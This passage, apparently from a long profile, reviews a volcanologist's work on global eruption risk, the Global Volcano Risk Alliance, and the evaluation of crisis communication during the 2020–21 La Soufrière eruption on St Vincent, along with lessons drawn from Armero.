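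That August she published a comment in *Nature*, "Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare", with Mike Cassidy, a volcanologist at the University of Birmingham. As a doctoral student, Cassidy had watched from a research ship as Eyjafjallajökull erupted, according to Nautilus' *Are We Ready for the Next Massive Volcano?* (2022). Mani was motivated partly by reading philosophers' worst-case scenarios about volcanoes, which made her feel that volcanologists "were being misrepresented", she says in Eos' *People Need to Think Bigger About Volcanic Catastrophes* (2022). Cassidy had begun to wonder during the COVID-19 pandemic how well the world was prepared for other unlikely disasters.

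The evidence for their one-in-six estimate, which refers to a magnitude 7 eruption, comes from polar ice. Large eruptions put sulphur into the stratosphere, some of it settles on the ice sheets, and researchers can date the layers in which it collects. The University of Cambridge press release cites 97 large eruptions in the past 60,000 years, and a rate of about one every 625 years, twice the earlier estimate. The probability follows from simple division:

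100 ÷ 625 = 0.16, or about one in six

If eruptions occur independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one in a century is slightly lower, 1 − e^(−0.16) ≈ 0.15, or about one in seven. The difference hardly matters because the count is uncertain. Sulphur in ice is only a rough guide to how much rock a volcano threw out, and scientists have located only a handful of the 97 eruptions.

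A magnitude 7 eruption does not have to become a global catastrophe. Tambora, the most recent magnitude 7, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about one degree. Harvests failed, and famine, violent uprisings and epidemics followed, but civilisation survived. Cassidy argues that the same eruption could do more damage now because the world has eight times as many people and over 40 times as much trade. Eos gives the increase in trade as 1,000 times. A larger population means more people to feed after a failed harvest. The effect of trade is less clear, because trade spreads shocks but also lets a country short of food buy it from one that still has some.

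The *Nature* comment drew headlines for a probability, a kind of headline that Sundaram and Mani warned against in 2025. CSER's list of coverage includes *The Times* with "One in six chance of a massive volcanic eruption this century", which is accurate. The figure is better founded than the subjective estimates that Sundaram and Mani criticise, because it rests on a count of past events. But it is hard to reconcile with Mani's message the year before the comment, that people worried too much about giant eruptions and too little about moderate ones. A reader could believe both warnings, since governments may be neglecting both dangers, but someone who saw only the headlines might reasonably be unsure which volcanoes to worry about.

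Mani and Cassidy aimed their comparison with asteroids at governments. They argue that a magnitude 7 eruption would have similar effects on the climate to a kilometre-wide asteroid and is hundreds of times more likely. Yet governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on asteroid threats, including a $300 million NASA mission, launched in 2021, to test whether a spacecraft could deflect one. The comparison is good evidence that volcanoes are neglected, but it does not show how much to spend on them. Engineers may be able to prevent an asteroid disaster by deflecting the asteroid, whereas a volcano observatory can only give warning. A better argument for spending is an estimate by Plag and colleagues, cited in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, that a global monitoring system costing $370 million a year would return at least ten times that in expected benefits.

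Mani and Cassidy propose several measures:

- **Finding dangerous volcanoes.** Researchers should take more cores from lakes and the sea floor, especially in Southeast Asia. Cassidy has since written that about 90% of VEI 6 eruptions followed at least a century of silence, so a quiet volcano is no reassurance.
- **Better monitoring.** Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer anywhere near them, and only a third of those data reached the global database on volcanic unrest. Mani and Cassidy also want a satellite dedicated to volcanoes, which volcanologists have requested for over 20 years.
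- **Public education**, so that people near a volcano know what to do.
- **Research on intervening directly**, either by countering the particles that cool the climate or by manipulating magma underground.

Einat Lev, a volcanologist at Columbia University who did not work on the comment, told Eos that dedicated satellite missions would be "a game changer". In *Facilitating Satellite-Based Monitoring of Volcanic Unrest and Eruptions Through Global Cooperation*, Bagnardi, Poland and colleagues (2026) have since invited volcanologists worldwide to join GVEWERS, an initiative that uses satellite observations to follow volcanic activity.

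The most speculative proposal is direct intervention, which Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani discuss in *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (2023). They suggest that research on removing volcanic particles from the stratosphere might be the most fruitful. An ethical reason to prefer this to working on magma is that drilling into a volcano could set off the eruption it was meant to prevent, and the people living nearby would suffer the consequences.

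Wilson, Cassidy, Boyd, Mani and two others studied the year 1815 in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* (2023), with a view to how people would eat if prevention and warning both failed. Climate models suggest that island nations in the Southern Hemisphere, such as New Zealand, might suffer less than the northern continents in a nuclear winter. Tambora is a real case to compare with these expectations, and its lessons could apply to any disaster that blocks sunlight, including an asteroid impact. Mani also co-wrote a chapter on natural global risks for *The Era of Global Risk* (2023).

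### The Global Volcano Risk Alliance

Mani and Cassidy then founded a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance. The Charity Commission's *Global Volcano Risk Alliance* gives its registration date as 18 February 2025. Cassidy chairs the seven trustees, who do not include Mani but do include Erouscilla Joseph, who wrote with her about crisis communication during La Soufrière's 2020–21 eruption.

The Tonga eruption is central to the Global Volcano Risk Alliance's appeal. In a LinkedIn post, the charity says the eruption "should have been our wake up call" and that the nearest seismometers were more than 700 kilometres away. But the eruption seems to have led to the charity only indirectly, through the *Nature* comment. In *Introducing* (2025), the post announcing the charity, Cassidy recalls that many volcanologists responded to the comment by wanting to help, but no organisation existed to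 coordinate them.

The charity runs scenario exercises for officials, lobbies for better monitoring, advises industries such as insurance and aviation, and teaches people who live near volcanoes. By the time of the announcement, it had raised over £92,000 in money and donated help. It had also piloted an education programme in northern Indonesia and written a policy brief that the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction featured in its 2025 *Global Assessment Report*. Cassidy calls the pilot successful but does not say what the pupils learned or whether their families prepared differently, two outcomes that Mani learned to separate during her doctorate.

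The founders sought £85,400 for 2026. The largest share, £35,000, was for expanding the Indonesian schools programme, and £11,000 was for a briefing on volcanic risk for diplomats at the UN in Geneva. Another £15,000 was for a visit to Bolivia to assess monitoring and preparedness and to test public information messages on different groups. The charity does not seem to have published results from any of these projects yet. The Bolivian tests are the closest to Mani's own research and could provide evidence, before an eruption, of which warnings people understand.

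## Crisis communication and public outreach, 2020–2026

Mani studied crisis communication, which takes place during or just before an emergency, on the island where she had tested her video game. Lava began to rise into the crater of La Soufrière, the island's volcano, on 27 December 2020, and the volcano erupted explosively in April 2021. The University of the West Indies Seismic Research Centre ran the public information campaign, and Mani then helped its staff evaluate how well it had worked.

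### Three months of lava and one night to leave

When the eruption began, money was short, the pandemic had restricted travel, and the monitoring network had shrunk to a single seismic station nine kilometres from the summit, according to Robertson, Barclay and colleagues (2023) in *An overview of the eruption of La Soufrière Volcano, St Vincent 2020–21*. The first signs were a hotspot in the crater, detected by satellite, and greyish-white gas above it, which a villager reported on social media. On 29 December a local team visited the crater and found a new lava dome. NEMO, the national emergency agency, raised the alert level from green to orange.

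For the next three months the lava spread slowly and did no damage beyond the volcano's upper slopes. This made the danger awkward to explain, because the official alert scale described a volcano building up to an explosion and fitted poorly with an eruption that had already started and was hurting nobody. The scientists were also unsure what would happen next. Every week or two, each of them estimated the probability that the lava would keep flowing, that the eruption would end, and that it would turn explosive. Until early March they consistently rated continued lava flow as the most likely outcome.

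On 8 April the instruments picked up repeated bands of tremor, and the scientists' median estimate of the probability of an explosion tripled to about 60%. At 4 p.m. the prime minister ordered people to leave the red zone, the area in most danger. The first explosion came at about 8:40 the next morning, less than 17 hours after the order. Robertson and colleagues call the warning "just-in-time" because it left enough time, at least in theory, to complete the evacuation. The explosions continued until 22 April.

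The eruption itself caused no recorded deaths, but the number of people who left is less certain. The Global Volcano Risk Alliance (2025), the charity Mani co-founded, puts it at over 20,000, and Caribbean News Service's *St Vincent and the Grenadines bouncing back 6 months after the eruption* puts it at about 22,400. Robertson and colleagues, who include scientists from the centre, say about 16,000. They also report that only 5,062 people lived in the red zone, so most of those who left must have lived outside it. Some of the counts may cover a wider area than others.

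### How the warnings reached people

In January 2021 the Seismic Research Centre issued a scientific advisory every other day, and its scientist in charge on the island gave regular radio briefings. Later, the centre and NEMO held "drive-by" meetings, in which staff with loudspeakers updated residents of the most exposed districts. They also sent announcements through WhatsApp groups and appeared on call-in programmes and Facebook Live. COVID-19 restrictions prevented most of the usual face-to-face outreach, so the campaign relied heavily on social media, television and radio.

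That August the centre and the University of Cambridge surveyed people on St Vincent about the campaign. While the survey was under way, Noel (2021) reported for the island's NBC Radio that the evaluation had three parts, including interviews with selected stakeholders. Mani and four co-authors published the results in *Evaluating the UWI-SRC crisis communications campaign* (2023).

They found that radio was the most important way to reach the population as a whole, but people in the communities closest to the danger relied more on one another for information. The Red Cross and local disaster preparedness groups carried messages to vulnerable residents and helped coordinate the evacuation.

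A likely reason for the difference is that people near the volcano needed more than news. A broadcast can announce a change in alert level to a whole island, but a family needs local volunteers to tell it who has room in a truck or who will fetch an elderly neighbour.

Mani, Edwards and colleagues also think that the campaign probably missed some of the people who most needed it: the elderly, children, and residents with poor literacy or little internet access. This judgement is plausible. The omission of children is notable because the centre's outreach had regularly included school visits before the pandemic.

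The evaluation has two weaknesses. Evacuees did not begin to go home until 15 September, so many people from the north were still displaced during the survey, which must have made a representative sample harder to find. The centre was also judging its own work, since Stacy Edwards, a co-author, managed its outreach and education section. To its credit, the team reported who the campaign had probably failed to reach.

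Robertson and colleagues note that a companion study, *Facts, Faith and Facebook* by Graham and others, also found that radio reached the widest audience and that personal contact mattered more near the volcano. The two studies share three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

There is less evidence on rumours. IAVCEI, the international volcanology association, describes the approach in a newsletter case study, *The UWI Seismic Research Centre's response to the 2020–2021 La Soufrière eruption* (2026). The centre and NEMO agreed on their messages so that they would not contradict each other, explained what they were unsure about, and kept up a constant presence in the media. IAVCEI credits this with sustaining trust and countering misinformation, but does not report how many people believed a rumour before or after a correction. In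 *Getting the story straight*, Krippner, Poppe and colleagues (2026) include La Soufrière among seven cases in which false information spread widely and volcanologists responded. Alia Juman, one of Mani's co-authors on the evaluation, took part, but Mani did not.

### Why the campaign cannot take all the credit

In a post that Mani shared on the eruption's fourth anniversary, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance attributed the successful evacuation to monitoring, coordination, education and communication. These causes are plausible, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed, so the lack of deaths does not prove that the communication worked.

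Officials needed both the new seismic stations, to get a timely warning they could pass on, and the hazard maps and evacuation plan, to know whom to move. IAVCEI also points to the Volcano-Ready Communities Project, which had taught people in high-risk areas about the hazards and how to respond. There is no evidence that Mani's game played any part. People living near the volcano also had direct warning, because they felt some of the earthquakes in early April.

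Practical help mattered as well as clear warnings. In research by Ferdinand and Badenock, summarised by Robertson and colleagues, residents of the exposed zones said they were willing to leave if they had the information they needed beforehand. But they worried about their homes, land and animals, and about whether they would have food and somewhere to stay.

In January 2024, student researchers visiting villages in the north-west heard about people who had ignored the evacuation orders and stayed at home, as they recount in Planet Forward's *Stories of Soufrière*. These people survived too, so the death toll is a poor measure of how many followed the advice. Pyroclastic flows, the deadliest hazard, seem to have started only after the early explosions had cleared away most of the old lava dome, which probably gave people who left late some extra time to escape.

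The 1979 eruption is the strongest reason for caution about the 2021 campaign's effect. Thousands of people reached safety then too, and nobody died, even though earthquakes had been recorded for less than 24 hours beforehand and social media did not yet exist. The 2021 campaign may still have made the evacuation faster, calmer or more complete. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who left, and people who stayed, when they decided and which message or person persuaded them. Even without that answer, the centre can use the evaluation's findings on radio and personal contact to decide where to put its effort next time.

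CSER records that Mani's collaboration with the centre earned her a runner-up place in 2022 for a University of Cambridge award for research impact and engagement.

### Forty years after Armero

Volcanologists' standard example of failed communication is Armero, a Colombian town of about 30,000 people. On 13 November 1985, the volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted and sent mudflows into the town. Mani and her colleagues put the death toll at over 23,000, while Eos' *How the Armero tragedy changed volcanology in Colombia* (2021) puts it above 25,000.

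A month before the disaster, Marta Calvache, a geologist studying the volcano, and her colleagues had sent Colombia's congress a report saying that an eruption was likely within months or years. The authorities mostly ignored it. When ash began to fall on Armero, one resident went to church for advice, and the priest told her to "enjoy this beautiful show". At about 6 p.m., five hours before the mudflows arrived, a fire truck's crew drove through the town telling people to stay at home.

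Personal contact worked well on St Vincent in 2021, when volunteers had accurate information and a plan. In Armero, people also turned to someone they trusted, but he reassured them when they should have been leaving. Local messengers' advice is only as good as their information, so they need to be taught before an eruption.

Colombia had no institution responsible for volcanoes in 1985. It now has 600 monitoring stations covering 23 active volcanoes, and 14 hazard maps. When Nevado del Ruiz erupted again in 1989, geologists issued daily updates and told people when to evacuate, and nobody died. But official warnings can also do harm. Near another volcano, Galeras, the authorities declared the community of Mapachico a risk zone after 2004. Lucio Figuero, an Indigenous leader there, told Eos that investment stopped and land lost so much value that residents could not afford to sell and move.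 Such losses give people reason to distrust later hazard maps.

For the 40th anniversary of the Armero disaster, Mani led a four-page comment in *Nature Geoscience*, *Lessons from 40 years of communicating volcanic risk during crises* (Mani, Barclay and colleagues, 2025). Its eight authors include Richard Robertson, who had helped with her game. They argue that communication has become central to managing volcanic crises since the disaster and that effective tools and programmes now exist, but that considerable challenges remain. The comment presents the judgement of experienced specialists and includes no new tests of these tools.

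More than 100 experts had discussed the same problems in Geneva that July. Their summary, *Workshop on Advancing Volcanic Hazards in Early Warnings for All* (2025), describes progress. Mobile networks now cover most of the world, so authorities can send an alert to every phone in an area, and a shared digital format lets them issue the same warning through several channels. The experts say outcomes have improved in St Vincent, Ecuador and the Philippines because officials agreed in advance what would trigger action and held regular drills.

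The remaining problems are mostly social and political. Early warnings still do not reach a third of the world's population, and they often miss the people most at risk. Some communities do not trust the authorities, and in some countries it is unclear which agency should issue the alert. It is also hard to keep people interested in a volcano that has been quiet for decades. The experts recommend using several channels in case one fails, building messages around scenarios, and having scientists work with communities between eruptions. The St Vincent evaluation supports using both broadcasts and local groups. Scenario-based messages still need a pre- and post-test like the one Mani ran with her game.

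### A gallery, a headset and a podcast

Mani has done most of her recent public work far from any volcano. In March 2025 she gave a talk on global volcanic risk at *Magma Rising*, an exhibition at the Heong Gallery in Cambridge. The talk was a chance to explain why an eruption could matter to people in Britain. She also ran workshops there that let visitors learn about lava by modelling it. In posts on Bluesky, Mani (2025) called the workshops "fun (and sticky!)" and said she loved seeing how excited people were to learn about volcanoes.

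That summer the Global Volcano Risk Alliance took two exhibits to IAVCEI's conference in Geneva. The Lava Dome is a virtual reality experience of a volcano, and Risk on the Rocks is a game that tests what players know about volcanic risk. Like the Lava Dome, Mani's doctoral project tried to show people an eruption they could not safely see in person.

She has reached larger audiences through the media. She and Mike Cassidy appear in a 2024 film by the German broadcaster DW that uses the Tonga eruption to argue for closer monitoring of volcanoes. In August 2025 she was a guest on the *Disorder* podcast episode "Are we prepared for global disasters?", recorded at a symposium on systemic risk, the risk that failure in one connected system spreads to others. Jane Kinninmont, who interviewed her, wrote afterwards that the conversations had given her own organisation, the United Nations Association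 in Britain, "useful food for thought", which is encouraging but is only one person's reaction.

None of these activities seems to have a published evaluation. Films and podcasts are hard to evaluate because their audiences are scattered and the hoped-for results, such as a government paying for more monitoring, may take years and have many causes. The Geneva exhibits would have been easier to test, because the charity could have randomly assigned visitors to play Risk on the Rocks either before or after trying the headset. Higher scores in the second group would probably have meant that the Lava Dome had taught them something.

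### Joining Forces

Mani has also tried to connect people who communicate about different kinds of risk. In June 2025 she helped to launch Joining Forces, a network for sharing knowledge about how to explain risks to the public and to decision-makers. IPUR, a Singapore institute that studies how the public understands risk, set up the network jointly with CSER and the British charity Sense about Science, according to IPUR's *New Joining Forces network sets out to grow Risk know-how worldwide* (2025). Mani convenes it with Olivia Jensen of IPUR and David Reid of the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The network builds on an earlier project that the foundation funds.

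The founders of Joining Forces held its first meeting at a risk analysis conference in Stavanger, Norway, where they asked attendees what they could offer and what they wanted in return. They hope to organise their own conference for "academically-minded practitioners and practically-minded academics". The network makes sense because many fields face the same questions. For example, a flood agency that relies on a phone app could learn from St Vincent that it also needs radio and people whom residents already know. But the network can only share good evidence if its members collect it, and it does not yet seem to have published any studies.
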